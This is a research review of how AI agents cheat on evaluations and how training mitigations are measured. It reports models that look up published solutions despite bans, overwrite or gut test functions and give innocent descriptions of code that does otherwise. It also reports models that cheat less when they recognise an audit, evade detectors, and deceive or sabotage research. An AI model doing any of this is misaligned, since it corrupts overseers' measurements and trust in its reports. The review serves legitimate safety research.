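Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled every transcript, and a program then searched for telltale phrases and commands. Where the two disagreed, the language model reviewed the transcript again, and a person settled the remaining cases. The researchers added the later steps after reading several hundred transcripts and finding that the language model overlooked cheating in those longer than 100 messages. The average transcript had about 111 messages. GPT-5's accuracy in judging short contest programs in *EvilGenie* may therefore be weak evidence of how well a language model can label these transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues did not measure their judge's sensitivity separately, and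 a person would probably never have reviewed a cheat that both the judge and the program missed.

They discarded one set of 23 runs, in which Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard prompt. The table shows the results of the other 1,495 runs. The pass rates under the two anti-cheating prompts and the figures in the last row are calculated from the published counts.

| | No instruction | Standard | Strictest |
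|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Pass rate, cheated or not | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate (passes without cheating) | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Number of cheated passes | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Cheating attempts per run without a clean solve | 44.7% | 29.1% | 13.0% |

Kouremetis and colleagues call the first row "cheat propensity". Its denominator is all runs, so it is a hack rate that includes failed attempts. The last row is closer to hacking propensity, and it fell by a similar proportion, so getting stuck less often does not fully explain why the models cheated less.

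### What happened to legitimate solves

The strictest prompt removed 67 cheated passes, and clean solves rose from 132 to 174. The prompts therefore lowered the hack rate without weakening performance, at least on average.

The rise also changes the meaning of the 15-point gap between the baseline pass rate and solve rate. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to cheating and call the scores inflated. GPT-5.4, for example, passed ten puzzles but only two cleanly, which they describe as fivefold inflation. Under the standard prompt, the same model solved nine puzzles cleanly, so its score of ten was close to what it could do honestly, and it had cheated on several puzzles without needing to. Across all models, the baseline pass rate of 41.5% exceeds the clean solve rates under the two anti-cheating prompts by 5.5 and 7.1 points. Those differences are better estimates of how far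 cheating exaggerated the models' ability.

Results for individual models are much less certain, because each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt. In 18.9% of pairs of runs without cheating, one run passed and the other failed. The researchers conclude that differences of up to four puzzles could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8 solved eight puzzles cleanly at baseline, 20 under the standard prompt and 14 under the strictest. The drop of six exceeds that margin, so the stricter wording may have reduced the number of puzzles this model solved honestly, but one such difference among 22 models is weak evidence.

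Three cryptography puzzles allow a cleaner measurement of the propensity to cheat. No model solved any of them honestly under either the baseline or the strictest prompt, so in those conditions they were comparable to deliberately unsolvable tasks. Models tried to cheat in 77% of runs on these puzzles at baseline, 57% under the standard prompt and 24% under the strictest. The strictest prompt therefore cut attempts by more than two-thirds, but the remaining rate was nearly three times the overall 8.5%.

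These puzzles also help test whether lost detection explains the fall from 33.0% to 8.5%. It could explain the whole fall only if sensitivity had dropped to about a quarter of its baseline value. Successful cheating that the detector missed would have counted as a clean solve. On the three puzzles, passes fell from 20 to four and none counted as clean, so undetected successes can't explain the decline there. Undetected attempts that failed would not show up as clean solves, so this check can't rule them out. On the other puzzles, some of the new clean solves could be undetected cheats or solutions that a model remembered from its training data.

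### Rules, shifts and backfires

At baseline, the models were not told to avoid published solutions. They had a search tool that they could use "without constraint", as Kouremetis (2026) writes in a shorter account on Dreadnode's website, also titled *Every Model Cheats*. Looking up the answer is still cheating by NIST's definition, but part of the fall from 33.0% to 18.6% may come from models that had misjudged what was allowed and stopped when they were told the rule.

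The cheating that persisted is more troubling. In seven cases under the strictest prompt, a model referred to the ban in its reasoning and then broke it. In one, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a published solution, reasoned that it should not read it, and went back to the puzzle. About 80 messages later, with its own attempts still failing, it read the solution and used it.

The two kinds of cheating responded differently to the prompts.

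| Runs that involved | No instruction | Standard | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for solutions online | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Searching the agent's own machine | 15 | 29 | 20 |

Seven models searched their own machines under the strictest prompt but had not done so at baseline. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that prompts may redirect some cheating, though they note that part of the shift came from heavy web users stopping altogether. The evidence for redirection is weak. An increase in local searches from 15 to 20 in about 500 runs could easily be chance, and Google's two models account for 12 of the 29 cases under the standard prompt. Without them, the counts are 13 at baseline and 17 under each of the other two prompts. It is safer to conclude that the prompts greatly reduced online lookups but did not reduce local searches. A developer who tracked only online lookups would have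 reported an 84% fall in cheating instead of 74%.

In the July 2026 account on the website, Kouremetis reported that the prompts telling models not to cheat had made four of them cheat more. The current version of the paper withdraws this interpretation and treats the increases as noise. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 puzzles at baseline and 16 under the standard prompt. Its sessions under that prompt were abnormally long, and the increase is not statistically significant once the researchers allow for the number of models they compared. Gemini 3 Flash never cheated under the strictest prompt.

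### Why earlier audits found less cheating

Earlier audits of Cybench had found little cheating. NIST reported successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. On SWE-bench Verified, models cheated successfully by looking up later versions of the code in 0.1% of logs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. On an internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit known software flaws, models succeeded without exploiting the intended flaw in 4.8% of logs.

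NIST used three language models to score each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with the intended solution available for comparison (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). The reported cases had an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. People then confirmed each successful cheat (*Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations*). These checks should keep false alarms low, but they don't recover cheats that the language models missed, and NIST presents its figures as lower bounds.

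The rate included only successful attempts, as a share of all logs. NIST found that failed attempts were much more common. In one analysis, all 14 models tried to guess a Cybench flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Kouremetis and colleagues would not have counted those guesses, because they treat guessing a flag as legitimate, so neither definition of cheating is simply broader than the other.

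Kouremetis and colleagues also cite the Meerkat study, an April 2026 audit that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%). The table uses common denominators for the three audits where the published counts allow it.

| Audit of Cybench | Attempts, share of runs | Successful cheats, share of runs | Cheated share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | | 0.3% | |
| Meerkat study | | | 3.4% |
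| Kouremetis and colleagues, no instruction | 33.0% | 15.4% | 37.1% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, standard | 18.6% | 6.2% | 14.7% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, strictest | 8.5% | 2.2% | 5.9% |

Counting only successes cuts the Dreadnode baseline from 33.0% to 15.4%, which is still about 50 times NIST's figure. Differences in models and tools probably explain much of the remaining gap. NIST's logs came from older models, and the four successful lookups all involved o3 or GPT-5. Those agents had to reach the internet through general programming tools, whereas Dreadnode's agents had a dedicated search tool. Of Dreadnode's 167 baseline runs with cheating, 161 involved online lookups.

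Instructions may also explain some of the difference. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' default prompts already discourage cheating. Their own results are consistent with this, since 5.9% of passes under the strictest prompt involved cheating, which is close to the Meerkat study's share. The Meerkat researchers also counted only confirmed uses of a published solution, whereas the Dreadnode team counted any search that was clearly looking for one. A developer therefore could not measure progress by comparing a new model's rate in one audit with an old model's rate in another, even if both figures are correct.

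AISI's results fall between the extremes. In its cybersecurity tests, models also have to find a flag, under rules that limit how they may do it, and a language model monitors each run for attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates of attempted cheating for five models, three of which were also in the Dreadnode audit.

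| Share of runs with a cheating attempt | AISI | Dreadnode, no instruction | Dreadnode, standard | Dreadnode, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |

For every model, AISI's rate lies between Dreadnode's rates with no instruction and with the strictest prompt. GPT-5.4 cheated most in all four columns, but the order of the other two models varies between columns. Each Dreadnode percentage comes from only 23 runs, so a single run moves it by 4.3 points. AISI did 475 runs of GPT-5.4.

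AISI estimated how many cases of cheating its monitor misses by checking it against examples that people had found, but did not publish the estimate. These examples are probably easier to spot than other cheats, so the check is likely to underestimate how many the monitor misses. AISI also asked the models whether they had cheated, and they did not consistently admit it.

### How evaluators compare an old model with a new one

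To show that a new model hacks less than its predecessor, an evaluator has to run both on the same tasks with the same prompts and tools, and use a detector that works equally well on both. Few published comparisons establish that all these conditions were met.

The rates of reward hacking that METR found varied widely with the choice of tasks. In its pre-release assessment of o3, METR found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of runs across two sets of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025). HCAST tests general autonomy, and RE-Bench tests AI research engineering. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* gives separate rates for the two sets, which Kouremetis and colleagues summarize as 0.7% of runs on HCAST and more than 30% on RE-Bench. In at least one RE-Bench task, the agent could read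 the scoring program.

With cheating rates of 0.7% on HCAST and 30% on RE-Bench, a model's overall rate would be 2.2% if RE-Bench supplied 5% of the runs and 15.4% if it supplied half. An evaluator who tested an old model on the even mixture and a new one mostly on HCAST could report a large improvement even if both models cheated at the same rate on each benchmark. More recently, AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is evidence of a continuing problem, but it does not provide a rate to compare with o3's.

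Anthropic has published direct comparisons on impossible tasks, where the solve rate is always zero. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report issued with the model), gives these hack rates.

| Impossible tasks | Prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No added instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
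| Computer use | Neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row, but the reduction ranges from 17% in the first row to 88% in the last. The 88% is partly due to the older model, which hacked more on computer tasks when the prompt discouraged hacking. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per condition, but also with larger numbers such as 80. If there were only 40, the first row would be 18 hacks against 15, which is no evidence of a difference, and the second would be 15 against 8, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

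The same card also gives much lower rates from training. *Section 4a*, from the same set of notes, reports that Anthropic flagged attempts to gain more access than the task allowed in about 0.2% of training episodes. The rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5%. The training figure covers one kind of misconduct across a great many episodes, most of which probably gave the model little reason to attempt it. The rates on impossible tasks are therefore a better measure of how the model behaves when stuck.

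For more recent models, Anthropic relies heavily on the automated behavioural audit. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model achieved the best audit scores to date. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, puts the audit at roughly 2,000 scenarios and reports that Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure. The audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so a better overall result is only indirect evidence about reward hacking. Anthropic had also broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. These additions make the tests more demanding, but earlier models' scores are comparable only where Anthropic ran those models on the new material. The Gray Swan tracker's results for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are more specific evidence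 of an improvement.

According to Kouremetis and colleagues, OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 give cybersecurity scores without an audit for cheating. They found no such audit of Anthropic's, Google's or xAI's cybersecurity results either, although Anthropic did exclude cheated runs from the software engineering scores in its Claude Opus 4.7 card. In AISI's tests, the cheating rate was 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If AISI ran the later models about as often as GPT-5.4, differences this small could be due to chance. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so its monitor may have missed a larger share of their cheating than of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

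### Models that recognize the audit

Even a perfect detector can give a misleading rate if the model behaves better during tests. In the formula, *m* would match *h*, but *h* would be lower in the audit than in ordinary use.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this by adding one sentence to the prompt of an environment with a planted loophole. The sentence stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the sentence and 53% with it. An evaluator who included the sentence would find that the new version had cut cheating by 87%, while one who left it out would find a cut of 40%. The result comes from one environment and one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most "telling" of the prompt changes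 in an earlier post, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

Anthropic's own audit also suggests that models are recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how much of an improvement in audit results would carry over to ordinary work.

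On a larger benchmark of planted loopholes that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. As a check, peralice ran Fable 5.2 on a task from an ordinary benchmark with flaws that nobody had planted, and it cheated there too. Based on this and other observations, peralice tentatively thinks that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 differs mainly in avoiding loopholes it can recognize as traps.

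The measured rate of 10% almost came out even lower. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had flagged, they looked like false alarms because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions were innocent. But the code used different numbers from the descriptions, which changed what the solutions did. A reviewer who trusted the descriptions would have dismissed real hacks, and the measured rate would have fallen most for the model that misreported its work.

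## Training experiments with a loophole-free control

Someone who audits a released model can't train it again without its loopholes to see how it would have turned out. Researchers who train small models themselves can, and the strongest test of a training mitigation has three arms:

- training with a loophole open and no mitigation;
- training with the loophole open and the mitigation applied;
- training with the loophole closed, which is the loophole-free control.

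All three arms start from the same model and use the same tasks and amount of training. The researchers test each trained model twice. They measure how often it hacks with the loophole open, and how many tasks it solves with the loophole closed, when hacking cannot inflate the count.

Suppose the unmitigated model hacks 80% of the time and solves 12% of problems once the loophole is closed, while the mitigated model hacks 2% of the time and solves 15%. The mitigation improves both figures, but it may also have limited learning. If the control solves 16%, the mitigated model has learned nearly everything it could from the training, but if the control solves 30%, the mitigation has also prevented most of the learning. Yang and colleagues had no such control for Rubric Dropout, so they had to judge from the training reward whether dropout had slowed learning.

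### The overwritten test function

*Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) applied this design to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model wrote solutions to medium and hard programming problems from the LeetCode website, and a function called `run_tests()` checked them. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not that the model could replace it. If the model's answer defined its own `run_tests()`, that version overwrote the real one.

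The researchers ran each answer against the real tests as well, so they could sort answers without a detector.

| Outcome | Passes the real tests | Defines its own `run_tests()` | Passes its own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | |
| Correct, with an attempted hack | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Failed hack | No | Yes | No |
| Incorrect | No | No | |

Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. With the loophole open and no mitigation, it discovered the hack within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run. Some of its test functions did nothing, and others printed results without checking them. After training, it hacked in about 79% of answers, compared with about 0% for the loophole-free control. The researchers renamed the function for this final test, for example to `verify_answer`, to check that the model hadn't just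 memorized `run_tests`.

In another 14% of answers, the unmitigated model solved the problem but also overwrote the test function. If any tampering counted as a hack, its hack rate would be 93%. The model solved between 14% and 21% of the problems, so it hacked at least 92% of the rest.

The 79% also depends on the prompt. When the prompt explained that the function raises an error if a test fails, the trained model hacked in only about 21% of answers. This was a single run, but it suggests that part of the original hacking occurred because the function's purpose was unclear.

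### Penalties and screening

An answer that passes the tests earns 3 points, plus 0.5 for correct formatting. The researchers tried two ways of using a detector that flags hacks. A penalty subtracts 3 points from each flagged answer. Screening drops flagged answers, so the model learns nothing from them.

The researchers started with a perfect detector that used the true labels, then randomly flipped some labels to reduce its accuracy to 90% or 70%. They also tested two realistic detectors. One was a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity and trained on examples of hacking from the same kind of environment. The other was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran training three times for each combination.

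| Detector | Hacking with a penalty | Hacking with screening | Coding with the loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | About 0% | 0.9% | Better than the control |
| True labels, some flipped | 15% on average at 90% accuracy, with one run in three hacking | More than with a penalty | Worse at lower accuracy, especially with a penalty |
| Probe | 0% | One run in three hacked | Better than with the judge |
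| Language-model judge | Reduced | Two runs in three hacked | Clearly worse than with the probe or true labels |

Some hacking survived even perfect screening, probably because the study doesn't count a correct answer that also overwrites the test function as a hack (second row of the outcome table). Screening therefore left such answers in the training data with their full reward. Attempts to overwrite the function kept becoming more common, and a few came with wrong solutions, which the study does count as hacks.

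The failure at 90% accuracy follows from the size of the penalty. A flagged hack earns 0.5 and an unflagged one earns 3.5, so the average hack earns

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 3.5=0.8.$$

An honest failure earns 0.5, so hacking still earns more than failing. If the detector catches a share *q* of hacks, the penalty must exceed 3/*q*, or 3.33 points here, for hacking to earn less than failing. The researchers suggest 4 points, but a larger penalty also takes more points from any honest answer the detector flags.

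Their follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), compares the average reward for hacking with the average reward for trying to solve the problem. If the model solves 35% of problems and the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt gets an average reward of about 1.25, compared with 0.8 for a hack. By the same calculation, hacking gets more reward when the solve rate is below 20%, and the model started at about that rate on these training problems.

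This explains why easier problems help. In the follow-up, all the unmitigated runs hacked on problems that the model initially solved 20% of the time, but only 60% of runs hacked on problems it initially solved 49% of the time. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made little difference, so they hadn't just delayed the hacking. A developer who adds easier problems along with a new penalty therefore needs a control with the same problems, or they will attribute both effects to the penalty.

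The judge in the first study classified only about half of answers correctly during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Early in training, when nearly every answer was honest, it must have flagged about half of the honest ones. That would explain why hacking fell and coding performance got worse. The probe was about 80% accurate, yet its penalty prevented hacking better than that of the detector randomly weakened to 90% accuracy. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of a hack. Accuracy also combines missed hacks with false alarms, so a less accurate detector may still miss fewer hacks.

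### Inoculation prompting

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which permits hacking during training only. In one prompt, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests. In another, they asked it to look for weaknesses in the training environment, and in a third, they described the loophole outright.

With inoculation, the model is supposed to hack during training, so only its behaviour without the inoculation prompt counts. Models from some runs rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt combined the instruction to pass the tests with a description of the loophole, but it also harmed coding performance most. In one run, the model never learned to hack during training, so that run can't show whether inoculation works.

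Khalifa and colleagues found that hacking nearly disappeared in Countdown-Code without the prompt. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger Qwen model in the same environment and found that inoculation reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, even with the strongest of several prompts. Developers can't assume that a prompt that worked for one model or task will work for another.

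### When a treated model beats its control

With true labels, models trained with either the penalty or screening programmed better than the control (p < 0.01). This surprised the researchers, who suggest that the control may have learned some hidden equivalent of an attempted hack, or that hacking is associated with poor reasoning in general.

The rewards make the result even stranger. An incorrect answer that overwrites the test function earns 0.5 after the penalty. It also earns 0.5 in the control, because it fails the real tests. A correct answer normally earns 3.5 in both. A perfect detector with this penalty therefore amounts to closing the loophole, so there is little reason to expect it to teach programming better than the control.

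The control still differed in that its prompt didn't mention a test function, and the training runs also differed by chance. The researchers could have removed the first difference by keeping the sentence about `run_tests()` in the control's prompt and blocking the overwriting. This result therefore doesn't show that countering a loophole during training makes a model more capable than training without one.

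### What three training runs can show

The researchers averaged the results on each of 113 test problems over three training runs and ten answers per run, then used a paired *t*-test to compare two methods problem by problem. This test shows whether the difference between these particular trained models would probably hold on other problems of the same kind, but not whether three new training runs would produce the same difference, since runs also differ by chance.

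With the weakened penalty, the average hack rate was 15%, but only one of the three runs hacked. That would be consistent with rates of about 45%, 0% and 0%. A test that treats the 113 problems as the sample would find the average clearly above zero. If the three runs are the sample instead, the standard error is 15 points, and the 95% confidence interval extends from zero to about 80%.

Three clean runs are also weak evidence that a method is reliable. A mitigation that fails in a third of runs would produce three clean runs 30% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, three clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%. Ten clean runs would lower that limit to 26%.

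Some of the study's findings rest on more runs: 15 with a penalty and 15 with screening, across the five detectors. Greater detector accuracy went with better coding performance in both groups, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.83. At equal detector accuracy, coding performance was 2.3 points higher with screening than with a penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). However, the hack rate exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run, a difference that chance could easily produce.

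The follow-up used ten runs per condition. With its ordinary probe and judge penalties, models still hacked in most runs, and coding performance was far below the control's. The follow-up also trained for 400 steps instead of 200, used a different judge model with a vaguer prompt, and trained its probe on examples from outside the environment, so the extra runs aren't the only reason for the different result. A probe trained on hacks from the environment itself did suppress hacking again. Wong and colleagues also found that models can learn to evade a detector during training, so its accuracy beforehand is a poor guide to its usefulness.

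### Agreeing with the patient

The workshop version of the study, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), adds a second environment that partially rewards the model for sycophancy. The paper reports that the best interventions in its two environments matched models trained without the loophole and did not significantly increase hacking.

In the follow-up's medical environment, patients ask a question and add a leading one that suggests a diagnosis. The suggestion is wrong half the time. For example, a patient who asks how everyday habits affect teeth might add, "Doesn't smoking actually help strengthen my gums?" An answer consistent with a real physician's earns 1 point, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion therefore earns more points on average whenever the model has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly,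 and it initially answered only 25% of these training questions correctly.

The study counts every match with a patient's wrong suggestion as a hack, but an ordinary medical error can also happen to match it. Even the control, a model trained without the loophole, therefore has a hack rate above zero, and researchers should expect a successful mitigation to reach that rate, not zero. Better versions of the probe and judge interventions did reach it, lowering the hack rate by 22.4 and 23.2 points, respectively, compared with no mitigation. The probe version reduced performance by 1.2 points.

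The measure of performance is weaker than in the programming environment because a language model decides whether an answer agrees with the physician's, both for the training reward and for the final evaluation. The model matched human judgements on 48 of 50 examples, but a policy trained against it may learn to exploit its errors, even with the patient's loophole closed. Policies did this with the judges used in rubric-based training.

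### Penalizing an internal sign of shortcuts

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) uses nearly the same programming environment to test a method based on representation engineering, which looks for directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts. The paper defines a hack as rewriting the evaluation code so that the evaluation passes without a real solution. It measures the hack rate when the model can edit that code and the solve rate when it can't.

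Their models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, first rewrote the tests but still included checks that their own solutions failed. For about 15 steps they then tried to solve the problems honestly, but they solved few and went back to rewriting the tests, this time so that the tests only printed results. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each training step, the models returned to hacking sooner. Like the results with easier problems, this suggests that models hack more when honest work is rarely rewarded.

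To find a "shortcut" direction, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about subjects other than programming. In one pair, one sentence describes a worker who improves a score by closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes a worker who fixes the problem properly. The direction is the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of sentence. The method, Advantage Modification, then measures how strongly each answer points in that direction.

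The training algorithm reinforces an answer according to how its reward compares with those of other answers to the same problem. Let *r* be an answer's reward and *z* its shortcut score, in standard deviations above the group's average. The more successful version of the method replaces the reward with

$$r'=\begin{cases} r\,\bigl(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\bigr) & \text{if } z>0\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{where}\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

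In the main experiments α is 2, so an answer that earns 3.5 and has a shortcut score one standard deviation above average ends up with −1.6. Since σ(*z*) is greater than one half for every positive *z*, any correct answer with an above-average shortcut score loses at least its entire reward. According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt. A score taken there would be identical for every answer to the same problem, leaving no differences to penalize, so the researchers presumably measured the answers themselves.

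A method that can punish correct answers might also harm ordinary training. Wu and Tang check for this by adding a fourth arm, in which they apply each mitigation with the loophole closed. The table gives the results for Phi-4-mini, in percent.

| Mitigation | Hack rate, trained with loophole open | Solve rate, trained with loophole open | Hack rate, trained with loophole closed | Solve rate, trained with loophole closed |
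|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 15.2 |
| Removing the shortcut direction while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Penalty from a language-model judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 15.0 |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting a fixed multiple of *z* | 64.8 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 12.7 |
| Advantage Modification, as in the formula | 24.9 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 15.0 |

The control in the first row solves 15.2% of problems, 14 points more than the model that learned to hack. Advantage Modification recovers 10.8 of those points, or 77%, and the judge penalty recovers 49%. Advantage Modification barely reduces performance when the loophole is closed, so a general weakening of training probably doesn't explain the reduction in hacking. But its hack rate of 24.9% is ten times the control's and would fail the standard in *Steering RL Training*, which requires a hack rate no higher than the control's.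 The pattern is the same for Llama-3.2-3B, which has a hack rate of 15.1% with Advantage Modification, compared with 78.9% for no mitigation and 1.9% for the control.

Wu and Tang also tested Qwen3-4B, but without a loophole-free control. The method cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the solve rate from 11.5% to 20.1%. Those are large improvements, but a reader can't tell how close 20.1% is to the solve rate that training without the loophole would have achieved.

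### Hacking after clean rewards

A control model needs to be tested with the loophole open even though it is never rewarded for hacking, because training can still increase its hacking. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, GPT-4o-mini hacked more after imitating only honest solutions, because the researchers had deleted the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.

It hacked nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks, with the instruction left in. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that sees the instruction during training may learn to hack only when told to.

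The researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1, but omitting the instruction always led to more hacking than keeping it did. The effect therefore doesn't depend on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up from its own writing. Training on the final programs alone would help show whether the reasoning passages are the cause, but the researchers hadn't tried it.

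The fact that a model was never rewarded for hacking therefore doesn't show that it is unlikely to hack. The controls in the Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini studies did hack rarely, but the researchers know this only because they tested the controls with the loophole open.

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) later turned the effect into a mitigation called recontextualization. The model generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on those answers under a prompt that permits it. The good behaviour is meant to carry over to the permissive prompt, as the test-passing habits carried over to prompts that contained no request for them.

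### Other loopholes

A three-arm experiment usually has the same loophole in training and in the final test. The Qwen3-4B study renames the test function to guard against memorization, but the trick is the same. The model might avoid that trick and still use another.

Ward and colleagues trained a model in Countdown-Code, where it can hack by replacing the test, removing one of the test's rules or changing the problem. Their detector caught only replaced tests. When they penalized flagged answers, the model stopped replacing the test, so the detector no longer found any hacks, but the model removed a rule in about 26% of answers, up from 1.6% before reinforcement learning.

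Their own method, GRAFT, instead uses the detector to decide which parameters each answer changes. It adds two sets of new parameters to the model. Flagged answers change only the first set, other answers change both, and the researchers delete the first set after training. The finished model almost never hacked in any of the three ways, and its solve rate with no loophole available was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When flagged answers weren't separated from the others, the model still hacked about 22% of the time, so deleting parameters alone doesn't explain the result. The researchers didn't train a model on the same task with the loophole closed, so the results don't show how much more the model could have learned.

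The choice of model also affects transfer. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* uses about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, some of which were held back from training. After training on the other exploits, Qwen models hacked significantly more on the held-back ones only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized much more readily. Much of the evidence on mitigations comes from Qwen models, which may learn specific exploits without becoming generally inclined to cheat. A mitigation that removes those exploits from such a model could leave more hacking in a model that had learned to cheat more broadly.

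To test transfer, researchers would keep the three arms and add a second kind of loophole that appears only in the final evaluation. If the mitigated model uses the new loophole no more often than the control does, the mitigation has reduced more than the original exploit. Khalifa and colleagues' penalties on Countdown-Code pass part of this test, since they also reduced, but didn't eliminate, hard-coded answers on ordinary programming problems.

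### Judging a mitigation by later misbehaviour

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) focuses on what else a model learns when it learns to hack. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to hack programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the hacks worked. As the model learned to hack, it also began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing tests, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging research. Misbehavior did not increase in a comparison run that penalized hacking.

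The paper reports three effective mitigations: preventing the hacking, making the model's safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting removed the wider misbehaviour "even when reward hacking is learned", so a model could exploit every faulty test it met and still count as a success when judged on wider misbehaviour. The paper's favoured explanation is that hacking with permission doesn't teach the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules.

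This outcome measures something different from the hack rate. A coding assistant that never sabotages anything may still rig its tests, which is a problem for the company selling it. A developer worried about sabotage might reasonably accept some rigged tests during training in exchange for a model that behaves well elsewhere. The disappointing inoculation results for Qwen3-4B don't contradict MacDiarmid and colleagues, because the Qwen3-4B study measured hacking after the prompt was removed and didn't test for wider misbehaviour.

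Misbehaviour of this kind is also harder to measure. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated parts of the work with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They found some striking examples, but not consistently across training runs. In their inoculation experiments, a prompt that asked the model to hack led to the most misbehaviour on average, the opposite of what MacDiarmid and colleagues would predict. Misbehaviour rates were low on all but one evaluation and the error bars were wide, so the researchers draw no firm conclusion. A handful of runs can reveal a good mitigation when the initial hack rate is 79%, but it takes many more when misbehaviour is occasional and appears only in some runs.
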